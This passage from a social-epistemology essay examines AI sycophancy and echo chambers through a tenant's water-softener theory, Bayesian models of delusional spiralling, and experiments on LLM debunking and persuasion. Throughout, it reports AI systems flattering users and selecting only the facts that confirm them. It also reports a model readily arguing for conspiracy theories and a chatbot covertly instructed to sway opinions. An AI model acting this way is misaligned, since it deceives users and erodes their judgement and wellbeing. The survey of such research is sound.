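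Nguyen also describes the reverse of bootstrapping, in which members of an echo chamber may treat independent outsiders as if one hidden source controlled them all, as when people say that climate scientists share a single script. The tenant could make both mistakes, by counting the deferential assistant as an independent witness and dismissing the doctor and the pharmacist as merely repeating the same textbook. Doctors do learn from the same textbooks, but they generally have good reasons for trusting them, so their agreement still counts as evidence. A tenant who no longer sees that it counts is moving from an epistemic bubble towards an echo chamber.

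### The reinforcement bubble and the flatterer

Anthony Perry calls the third structure a "reinforcement bubble", which he proposes as an extension of Nguyen's classification. The Synapse Social index lists the paper, now in its second version, without a journal or any sign of peer review, so for now the term is one philosopher's suggestion. Perry thinks that researchers who test whether a model agrees with a false statement miss the deeper harm, which is that the user of an assistant that agrees with everything loses what disagreement normally contributes to knowledge. He names three mechanisms, "confidence inflation, challenge atrophy, and empathic substitution", and draws on studies with more than 5,400 participants in total.

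Confidence inflation seems much like bootstrapped corroboration, which Nguyen already counts among the dangers of bubbles. Empathic substitution seems close to Osler's account of a chatbot that takes another person's place. Challenge atrophy is the most likely to be new, if it means that people who rarely meet disagreement get worse at handling it. A user out of practice might take the doctor's objection as an insult, even though nobody had tried to discredit the doctor. Exposure to disagreement would then fail to burst the bubble, even without the discrediting that defines an echo chamber.

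Perry also compares sycophantic AI with consulting, the media and clinical practice, where the wrong incentives can corrupt an institution's advice. A consultant who wants another contract has a reason to tell the client that the plan is sound. The comparison is good, but it suggests that the structure is old. Kings had courtiers who always agreed with them, and an assistant mainly makes the arrangement affordable to more people. In the second version of the paper, Perry adds cases from 2023 to 2025 and argues that sycophantic companion chatbots contributed to users' deaths and to symptoms resembling psychosis. That is a stronger causal claim than Au Yeung and colleagues made about psychosis.

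A writer for The Scholarly Kitchen uses a similar phrase, "reinforcement bias", for a feedback loop between a person's confirmation bias and the personal context that an assistant builds up. The phrase describes a process that could lead to a bubble, an echo chamber or neither.

Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits examine AI sycophancy as a matter of character. According to CheeLinks' *AI chatbots prioritizing flattery over facts is risky*, they published their account in the journal *AI and Ethics* in February 2026 and wrote about the risks for The Conversation that May. In an abstract for a talk at Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, Turner calls AI sycophancy a vice in Aristotle's sense. Aristotle distinguished the obsequious person, who wants to be pleasant to everyone, from the flatterer, who is pleasant for gain. Turner argues that AI sycophancy can take either form, that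 it harms liberal-democratic institutions as well as individuals, and that it rules out true friendship with an AI.

An assistant has no money to gain, but the company that sells it does. According to *When the market asks no price*, Turner and Eisikovits identify three commercial pressures that favour sycophancy: measures of engagement, the collection of data and the wish to avoid liability. The difference between obsequiousness and flattery also matters to a user deciding how far to trust the assistant. An obsequious assistant agrees with whatever the user believes, so its agreement is worthless but doesn't push the user towards any particular belief. A flattering assistant may do so. If the company gains from long conversations, its assistant might encourage whichever beliefs bring the tenant back, and an unexplained complaint about the water would probably do that better than advice to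 drink less coffee.

Turner calls the problem "uniquely intractable" because people are biased towards validation. The evidence for that is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment on how AI advice affects people's choices, found little sign that market forces or users' choice of models push towards more distorting sycophancy. People may enjoy flattery without seeking out the assistant that misleads them most.

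Training combines the preferences of many raters, each of whom may have only a slight weakness for agreement. In a related argument that doesn't treat the model as an agent, Humphreys asks whether the combined result could count as a collective epistemic vice, a bad intellectual character trait that no single rater needs to have. On either account, the fault lies in the assistant as a source of information, and the shape of the network around the user matters less.

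### Whether the source or the structure is at fault

Lackey had already made the general case for blaming the source, whereas most accounts blame the closed structure of echo chambers. At a workshop described in New Public Sphere's *Epistemology 1 Report* (2020), she questioned the focus on echo chambers as the key to fake news. In *Echo chambers, fake news, and social epistemology* (2021), Lackey discusses the familiar complaint that Donald Trump made an echo chamber for himself by watching only Fox News and similar outlets. She argues that the mistake was relying on an unreliable source, not relying on a single one. In her view, echo chambers are not bad in themselves, so a criticism has to address what the source says.

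The hardest test of this view for a deferential assistant is a user who happens to be right. Suppose the tenant's neighbour thinks that evening coffee is keeping her awake, and it is. The assistant agrees, she gives up the coffee and she sleeps. Everything it told her was true, and its encouragement helped if she had been hesitating. Lackey's view doesn't excuse the assistant just because this answer was correct. Lackey can still object that the assistant is unreliable, because it would have been just as encouraging if the neighbour had blamed the softener.

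Yet it is hard to say how reliable this assistant is, because an assistant that always agrees is exactly as accurate as the person talking to it. If the neighbour is right about her sleep 90% of the time, so is the assistant, which makes it more accurate than one that assesses each case independently and is right 80% of the time. But the less accurate assistant is far more useful to her. Its agreement should raise her confidence from 90% to 97%, and its objection should lower it to 69%, while the agreeable assistant's reply should always leave it at 90%. She therefore needs a source that would answer differently if she were wrong, which a high share of true answers does not guarantee.

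A deferential assistant's accuracy depends on its user, whereas Fox News is equally reliable whoever is watching. This dependence is part of how the assistant and user are connected. Lackey's objection works well against the idea that a person must always consult many sources, since one good doctor may be better than a dozen websites. It works less well here, because explaining what makes the assistant a bad source requires describing the structure of that connection.

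Carey and Ventham go further than Lackey and argue that people need echo chambers. Nobody has time to weigh every view, so people rely on groups that amplify some claims and discount others. Carey and Ventham draw four features from earlier definitions: an enclosed setting, a shared core belief, the amplification of that belief and the manipulation of trust. A conversation with a deferential assistant has the first feature if the setting can be very small. Carey and Ventham allow for settings in which information flows mostly one way, such as a video blogger and an audience. The user supplies the core belief, and the assistant amplifies it by repeating it back in a form that sounds stronger. Only the manipulation of trust is doubtful, although Carey and Ventham accept that an algorithm or another part of the structure can do the crediting and discrediting without a manipulator.

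If they are right that such definitions cover almost every social group, then showing that an assistant fits one of them proves little. Nguyen partly agrees. He says that if someone supports conversion therapy, he discredits them on all social and moral topics, and that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to regard most people as corrupt and untrustworthy. In his view, echo chambers go wrong because they discredit outsiders for being outsiders, regardless of their merits. An assistant is right to tell the tenant to ignore a website selling magnetic water bracelets, even though this also widens the gap in trust between the assistant and an outside source. The assistant would be wrong to dismiss the doctor merely for disagreeing with the tenant.

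### What happens when good evidence arrives

The readings predict different responses when the tenant meets good evidence from outside. Suppose the doctor examines the tenant and says the water is not to blame. If the tenant was in a bubble, the doctor's opinion should change the tenant's mind. In an echo chamber, the belief should stay the same, or harden if the tenant takes the doctor's dismissal as further proof.

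Dependent agreement produces a less obvious pattern. Suppose the tenant starts at 50% and rises to 80% after mistaking the assistant's agreement for an independent opinion. Suppose also, as before, that the tenant expects a doctor to dismiss the theory with a probability of 20% if it is true and 80% if it is false. The doctor's dismissal should then bring the tenant back to 50%. Without the assistant, it would have brought them down to 20%. The tenant has given the doctor's opinion its full weight, but it has only cancelled the effect of the assistant's reply. Somebody who then found the tenant still half convinced might wrongly conclude that they distrusted doctors. To tell whether they did, a researcher would have to measure how far the belief moved as well as where it ended up.

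The researcher could also show the tenant that the assistant agrees with people who blame the mattress, the moon or the neighbour's wifi. If only the assistant's dependent agreement had raised the tenant's confidence, that confidence should now drop to 20%. If the tenant had come to distrust doctors, learning about the assistant might not restore trust in them, especially if the distrust now rested on memories of bad appointments.

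The kind of evidence matters too. Nguyen points out that people have to trust others for almost all the evidence they don't gather themselves. A tenant who rejects the doctor's word but changes their mind after a fair trial with the softener off probably has a problem with trust. One who explains away both may simply be attached to the theory. The uneven scrutiny that Kelly describes happens without an assistant too, so the researcher would need a comparison group who were equally confident but had never discussed the matter with one. The researcher should also measure the tenant's confidence again after they next talk to the assistant. If the doctor's opinion lowers it and the assistant restores it, the first measurement would suggest a bubble, but the second would look more like an echo chamber.

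*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* offers some indirect evidence against the idea that an agreeable assistant usually cuts its user off. The study examined the worry about personalised echo chambers, and its ordinary model used measurably sycophantic language. On average, talking to that model made people's choices more alike, improved accuracy where there was a correct answer and made people more confident. If each user had been isolated with their own opinion, their choices should have become less alike, so the model's information reached people despite its flattery. Choices converged less when the researchers made the model more sycophantic.

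However, the result concerns what people do with the assistant's advice, not how they treat a doctor who later contradicts it. Greater confidence is also ambiguous. It is welcome in people who have become more accurate, but it may be a sign of bootstrapping in the rest. The researchers think sycophancy may do more to confirm people's choices in areas closer to their identity. A theory about a water softener isn't normally close to a person's identity, but it might be if the tenant had spent a year campaigning against the landlord.

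## The view that talking to an assistant corrects false beliefs

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an assistant flattered people and still left them more accurate, so assistants may correct false beliefs rather than reinforce them. The philosopher Dan Williams thinks so. He argues that social media took influence away from experts, and that language models are "a technocratising force" that gives it back. Roper (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* According to the news site Hvylya, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, expert bodies that would gather facts and explain them to the public.

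The optimistic view relies on three supposed advantages. An assistant can draw on information about almost every theory a person might bring to it, while human sceptics often know less about a conspiracy theory than its believers do. It will also go through the believer's reasons one at a time for as long as the believer likes. And it has no social stake. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, suggest that people may find it easier to admit doubt to a machine in private than to another person. The tenant's doctor has ten minutes and the landlord has money at stake, but the assistant has neither problem. If that makes the tenant more willing to listen, an assistant might even reach someone in an echo chamber, because it is an outside source that nobody has yet taught them to distrust.

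### The first debunking experiments

The main evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo summarised this in a short statement, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers gave the model the participant's reasons and rating, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the theory. The participant then had three rounds of conversation with the model, while a control group talked to it about something else. Afterwards, all participants rated their statement again.

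In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers followed up with participants in the first study after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound in belief. Belief in 15 other well-known conspiracy theories also dropped by about three points, although the conversation was usually about something else.

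Many of these believers behaved more like people in an epistemic bubble, who change their minds when somebody answers their reasons, even though conspiracy theorists are supposed to be the clearest case of people who explain away contrary evidence, as the Pizzagate forum did. Even among those who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group. But in the first study, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three-quarters still thought it at least as likely as not. People who trusted institutions and AI more also tended to change their beliefs more, as one would expect if distrust of outsiders protects some beliefs.

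The method also works on very recent events. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried it within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations reduced participants' belief in their own theories by about seven points more than an unrelated chat did, and by about six points more than reading a list of the known facts did. Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model offered less evidence than usual and more often urged people to wait for more.

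The researchers also checked whether the conversations made people more sceptical of later conspiracy theories. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from most people. The Kirk experiment had no significant effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting at a church in Michigan, but general belief in conspiracies was about three points lower. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the method to some of the oldest conspiracy theories.

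### Whether facts or rapport did the work

A friendly listener who takes someone's theory seriously might change that person's mind for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,193 people in total, that removed possible causes one at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows the results of the first, in which 1,290 people talked to GPT-4.

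| Change to the original design | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Instruction to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warning that the AI will try to change the person's mind | 9.1 |
| Statement to be rated leaves out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| First rating comes before the person sets out their evidence | 10.3 |
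| Ban on evidence and reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the ban made a clear difference. Under the ban, the model still told people that their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific empirical claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

Under the ban, the model built as much rapport as in the original design, but its effect fell by about two-thirds. When the researchers told it to inform rather than persuade, it built much less rapport with no detectable loss of effect. Similarly, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no evidence that flattery and validation made critical information easier to accept. An assistant may therefore not need to flatter the tenant before correcting them.

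The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. The full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, while an unrelated chat, used as the control, lowered it by 1.4. A single message responding to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect after adjusting for the control. The assistant's wide knowledge therefore seems to matter much more than its ability to keep replying.

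These experiments could miss fairly large differences. Each comparison in the first could reliably detect only a gap of at least six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect, so rapport might still help a little. The ban also removed several things at once, including sources, precise claims and logical argument. Soon after the Trump shooting, the model had few facts to offer but could still use argument, which helps to explain how it persuaded people. For example, it could point out that missing information is not evidence of a plot, which the ban would have ruled out.

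Costello and colleagues also checked whether a believer's social circle protected the belief. Among people who said that most or all of those close to them shared the theory, the full dialogue still lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat. Having heard many counterarguments before made no detectable difference, but people who had found those arguments weak lowered their belief less. The researchers conclude that conspiracy theories may survive because believers rarely meet relevant counterevidence. That would put believers in what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble. This explanation probably fits many people who sign up for online studies better than it fits the most committed believers, who may not sign up.

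### Whether it helps to be a machine

If assistants succeed partly because they have no social stake, the same words should work less well when people think a human wrote them. Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". GPT-4o wrote the replies in both cases, and the label made no significant difference. In the "expert" group, 21% suspected an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

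The same study included people with beliefs that most experts reject but that involve no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims. Their confidence fell by about five points, compared with ten for conspiracy theories. The tenant's theory is this kind of belief, so the smaller figure is the better guide to what a similar conversation might achieve with the tenant.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a model introduced either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and by 13.8 with the human one. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would work better. Participants also saw the model as less neutral, and as more of a threat to their freedom and self-image, when it was labelled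 an AI.

The researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human, which might have left a more trusting group. But the people excluded had similar beliefs, ages and education to those who stayed, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for gender, the one difference they found. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, or that they have become warier of it in general. Neither study supports the idea that believers listen because the speaker is a machine.

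People can also stop seeing an assistant as neutral. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for mainstream economists' view of an economic policy with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with it. ChatGPT was less persuasive with participants who had first been warned that its training data leaned towards the opposing political party. The published version, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, also reports that the stronger form of the warning made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again and slightly lowered their trust in chatbots generally.

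A radio host who tells listeners not to trust newspapers can also tell them not to trust chatbots. Those listeners would then be less persuaded by a chatbot's facts, which produced most of the effect in *Just the Facts*. The hope that an assistant could correct false beliefs among people in echo chambers therefore depends on nobody having discredited it first.

### Corrected beliefs without better judgement

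Correcting a false belief may leave people no better at spotting the next false claim. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. After judging each item, participants discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, which argued against wrong judgements and supported right ones. They then judged new items alone.

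With the assistant's help, accuracy rose by 21% on average. But by the fourth week, participants' accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start, with the largest decline on fake items. The sample was small, and everyone in the study used the assistant, so some of the decline may have come from boredom rather than from relying on it. The safest conclusion is that a month of corrections from the assistant did not make these participants more accurate without it.

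The result counts against the view that flattery alone causes dependence. Perry attributes "challenge atrophy" to a lack of disagreement, but this assistant disagreed with people whenever they were wrong. It was also unusually reliable, because the researchers had already removed the items that the model misjudged. People who get used to such an assistant may be poorly prepared for one that agrees with whatever they say.

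### The instruction to argue

The main objection to the optimistic view is that the debunking models were following instructions to argue. The researchers chose the side, gave the model the believer's reasons and told it to change the believer's mind. Nobody does this for the tenant, who opens an ordinary assistant and says the water is to blame. The experiments show what an assistant can do when somebody has decided in advance that the user is wrong, whereas a deferential assistant starts by assuming the user is right. Boissin and colleagues used GPT-4o for the debunking, and OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to the same model for validating users' doubts.

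The same ability can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told the model to argue for or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for it. The model almost always complied. When it promoted the theory, participants also thought its arguments were better and the conversation was less adversarial, perhaps because it was encouraging something they already found plausible.

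When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, raising belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. A developer's rules can therefore favour the truth even when an instruction doesn't. The 4.6-point rise still matters because about nine in ten of the theories were false, which means an assistant can push someone towards a false belief without telling many outright lies.

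Participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell below its starting level. This gives some support to the optimistic view, because being misled by an assistant did not stop people from accepting a correction, even from another assistant, at least within a single session.

One condition in *Just the Facts* also weakens the objection slightly. The researchers asked the model to set out the main evidence about the theory, explain which claims were true or false and answer the person's claims. It lowered belief by 11.6 points without being told to persuade. The tenant could make much the same request about softened water, but a tenant who feels sure of the answer has little reason to. Whether they hear the evidence then depends on what the assistant does without being asked.

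### What ordinary assistants do by default

Some evidence suggests that assistants move people towards better-informed views even when they are not told to argue. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six popular models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They compared the resulting opinion changes with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. Across 65 proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. People who had only talked to a model about travel showed no such pattern.

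This is encouraging, but a deliberative poll measures informed public opinion, not expert opinion. The conversations also failed to reproduce one of the polls' main benefits. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on an eleven-point scale in the polls, but was practically unchanged after the conversations. A model can supply the facts people would have learned at a poll, but someone talking to it alone does not meet anyone from the other party.

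*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, also found that a model changed people's opinions without instructions to persuade them. The effect was stronger among people who initially disagreed with the model, which is hard to explain if it just agreed with each person.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is the clearest test of an assistant that both flatters and informs. In it, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or what a tax bill would be. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary model gave supported what the person was already inclined to do. People's choices still converged by 0.22 standard deviations, and accuracy rose by 0.12. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected people who leaned in opposite directions to end up further apart.

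The proposed explanation is that people expect an assistant to be agreeable, so they discount its approval and use its information. The tenant, for example, would give little weight to the assistant's agreement but would notice when it mentioned coffee. People who used AI at least once a week converged more than those who used it less, which supports this explanation. But the participants had only just read the problem about the tax bill, so they had little to lose by changing their minds, unlike someone who had spent months defending a view or had already written to the landlord.

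Evidence about the wider public is weaker. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) discusses an article in which John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times used data from a large American election survey to argue that social media polarises opinion while AI favours the views of experts. A critic writing for UnHerd (2026) objected that the analysis used language models to simulate the users, and apparently estimated their change of opinion by taking an arbitrarily weighted average of what the two sides said. If so, the article shows which views the models favour, but not whether they change real people's opinions.

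In everyday use, the occasions for correction may also be rare. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation about the policy moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much. The model was persuasive when the policy was discussed, but the subject seldom came up. The tenant, however, raises the water theory themselves, possibly every night, so a deferential assistant has many chances to correct it but doesn't use them.

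## Whether agreement alone can mislead a rational user

A tenant who raises the water theory every night and always hears agreement may end up certain of it. Careless thinking could explain this, since people like hearing that they are right and may forget that the assistant tends to agree. A modeller can test whether careless thinking is necessary by giving a simulated user flawless reasoning and seeing whether an agreeable assistant still leads them astray. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly. They had in mind people like Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe, within weeks of conversations with a chatbot, that he lived in a false universe.

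### The model, step by step

The world is in one of two states. In the tenant's case, either the softened water causes the bad sleep or it doesn't, and suppose that it doesn't. The tenant starts undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The tenant voices an opinion, which depends on chance and on their current belief. A tenant who is 70% sure of the water theory voices it 70% of the time and voices the opposite view 30% of the time.
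2. The assistant privately looks up two facts. Each points towards the truth with a probability of 3/5 and towards the falsehood with a probability of 2/5.
3. The assistant reports one item. With probability π it is sycophantic and picks whatever would most strengthen the opinion the tenant has just voiced. Otherwise it is impartial and reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The tenant updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

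Chandra and colleagues use the example of vaccine safety, where the facts are headlines about, for instance, a study that finds no link with autism or a child's severe allergic reaction. The assistant responds only to the user's latest opinion. It does not steer the user toward a predetermined conclusion, and it does not need information about whether vaccines are safe.

They compare two versions of the assistant and two kinds of user. One assistant may fabricate evidence when it is being sycophantic. The other is a factual sycophant, which says only true things but picks the fact that best supports what the user has just said. The naive user assumes that the assistant is always impartial. The informed user knows how a sycophantic assistant picks its replies but not how often the assistant is sycophantic (π). This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates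 π and the truth together from the replies.

### How selected truths add up

A naive user takes each item at face value. An item is 1.5 times as likely if the view it supports is true, so it multiplies the odds on that view by 1.5. Once the tenant has seen 12 more items for the water theory than against it, the odds are about 130 to 1, and the tenant is 99.2% sure. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral when a user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, because people may act on a belief they hold that firmly, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

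An impartial assistant's items support the false water theory 40% of the time. When the tenant voices that theory, a factual sycophant can truthfully support it unless both facts count against it. The chance that both do is 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%, so the sycophant can support the theory 64% of the time. When the tenant voices the correct view, only 16% of the sycophant's items support the false theory.

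While the tenant is undecided, these two cases average out at 40%, the same as for an impartial assistant. The danger is that the first few items happen to favour the water theory, which is false. The tenant then voices it more often, and the assistant finds more support for it. If the assistant is always sycophantic, most of what the tenant hears supports the theory once the tenant is more than 71% sure of it, which takes a surplus of just three misleading items.

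The table shows the chance that an undecided, naive user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood before becoming 99% sure of the truth. The figures follow from the probabilities above, with no limit on the number of rounds. In the last column, the user voices the false view every time instead of switching between views as in the model.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Fabricating assistant | Factual sycophant | Factual sycophant, user always voices the false view |
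|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% | 72% |
| All | 50% | 15% | Over 99% |

A ban on fabrication therefore helps a good deal, but much less if the user always brings up the same suspicion, as the tenant does by starting every conversation with a question about the water. Someone can do this while still quite unsure that the suspicion is right, just because it is easier to ask about a worry than about its absence.

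It is hard to say which row describes real assistants. Chandra and colleagues cite 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but that range comes from SycEval's rebuttal tests, which don't measure which facts models choose. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides a closer measure, finding that 62% of the considerations a real model gave supported the user's leaning. In the formal model, an undecided user would hear the same share from a factual assistant that was sycophantic half the time. A prompt that made the real model more sycophantic raised the share to 77%, slightly above the 74% that a factual sycophant could reach with two facts to choose from.

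A factual sycophant can mislead more often when it has more facts to choose from. Chandra and colleagues chose two for convenience, but a real assistant can draw on far more. With ten facts each round, it could truthfully support the falsehood 99% of the time, and a naive user would be hardly better off than with an assistant that made things up. Users are somewhat safer when most of the evidence points towards the truth. If nine facts in ten did, a sycophant with two facts could support the falsehood only 19% of the time, though one with ten could still do so 65% of the time. Selective truth-telling is therefore most dangerous when the evidence is mixed, as it is for most explanations of bad sleep.

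### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table compares how often users spiralled with how often users of an always impartial assistant did.

| User | Assistant | Rate of catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | Rises with π to 50%, and is significantly above the impartial rate from π = 0.1 |
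| Naive | Factual | Lower, but also rises with π and is significantly above the impartial rate from π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Fabricating | Much lower; significantly above the impartial rate from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declines |
| Informed | Factual | Lower than for naive users, but rises with π and is significantly above the impartial rate from π = 0.2 |

To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of inaccuracy, the researchers also simulated an assistant that made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said. Naive users spiralled with this assistant too, but significantly less often than with one that made up evidence to support their opinions.

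The decline in the third row occurs because the informed user can detect the assistant's sycophancy. Since an undecided user voices each view about half the time, an impartial assistant's items match the voiced view about half the time, whereas a fabricating assistant that is always sycophantic matches it every time. After about ten matches in a row, the informed user can be fairly sure the assistant is sycophantic and discounts whatever it says. They neither spiral nor learn anything, and their belief stays near 50%. A fabricating assistant that is sycophantic less often is more dangerous to this user, because it provides enough honest evidence to keep their trust.

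Informed users spiralled more often with the factual assistant than with the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts are harder to detect statistically than fabricated ones, and a calculation supports this. Suppose the tenant favours the water theory, which is false, and voices it nearly every time. A factual assistant that is always sycophantic will support the theory 64% of the time, while an impartial assistant would support it 60% of the time if it were true. Telling the two apart reliably would take roughly a thousand replies.

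There is still a limit on how often an informed user can go wrong, because this user has a correct picture of how the assistant might behave. For 99% confidence in the water theory to be justified, at least 99 users must hold it correctly for each one who holds it mistakenly. Even if every informed user would become that confident when the theory is true, no more than about one in 99 can ever do so when it is false, on average across the levels of sycophancy the user thought possible. The naive user has no such protection, and most of the harm in the model comes from that user's mistaken belief that the assistant is impartial.

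Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increases are sometimes small but argue that they matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". They also argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it is unsurprising that ordinary people are too. This second argument is less certain, because a stubborn or inattentive person who barely reacts to each reply reasons worse than the ideal user but would take much longer to reach 99%. But Torres and Allan Brooks, a man who wrongly believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic and carried on spiralling. Chandra and colleagues mention studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. Their model doesn't account for people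 who accept or like sycophancy, because its user cares only about the truth.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Someone who knows exactly how an assistant chooses its evidence can still be worse off for listening. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 in every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only those 30 after a perfect one.

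The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less accurate investigation, which points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When a result points to guilt, the judge knows there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her belief still averages 30% across all 100 cases (60 at 50% and 40 at zero), but it reaches the threshold for conviction more often.

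The comparison explains how a strategic source can change what a fully informed person does. But the judge has not become overconfident, because half of the people she convicts are guilty, as she expects. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can design the investigation but cannot hide its result, whereas the factual sycophant leaves out one of its two facts every round. The prosecutor also wants the same verdict every time, while the sycophant changes sides whenever the user does.

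Informed users do much better in a model in the appendix of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. The assistant there always reports its honest estimate shifted towards the user's view, and the user knows the average size of the shift. Suppose two people are deciding how much of a sum to invest. One leans towards 40% and the other towards 60%, and the assistant's honest estimate is 50%. It tells the first person 45% and the second 55%. If both expect a shift of five points, each can undo it and recover the 50%. If they then give the assistant's view and their own equal weight, they end up at 45% and 55%, half as far apart as they began.

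If the two users expect no shift, they end up at 42.5% and 57.5%, which is still closer together, but by less. They would move further apart only if the shift exceeded what they expected by more than ten points. This model is more hopeful than that of Chandra and colleagues because users can subtract a shift they know about, whereas they can't recover a fact that the assistant never mentioned. Which model fits better probably depends on the question. An assistant can shift its estimate of a tax bill, while its explanation of bad sleep depends on which causes it mentions.

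### Evidence that comes from the user's own hypothesis

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. The assistant they describe supplies the sort of evidence that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, rather than looking for the most flattering fact. The user treats this as evidence about the world.

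Suppose the tenant is 70% sure of the water theory, and 60% of the evidence would support it if it were true but only 40% if it were false. The tenant voices the theory with 70% probability and then hears a supporting item 60% of the time. They voice the opposite view with 30% probability and then hear an item supporting the water theory 40% of the time. The overall chance of a supporting item is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. By Bayes' rule, a supporting item would raise the tenant's belief to 77.8%, while an opposing item would lower it to 60.9%. Weighted by how likely each item is, these two beliefs average exactly 70%.

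The same thing happens with any number of hypotheses. Write *p*(*h*) for the user's belief in a hypothesis *h*, and *p*(*d* | *h*) for the chance of seeing the item *d* if *h* is true. The user names a hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it, and the assistant generates an item from that hypothesis. The chance that the user sees *d* is therefore *p*(*d*), the chance they would have given it themselves. The user's average belief in *h* after the reply is

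Σ *p*(*d*) × [*p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)] = Σ *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*),

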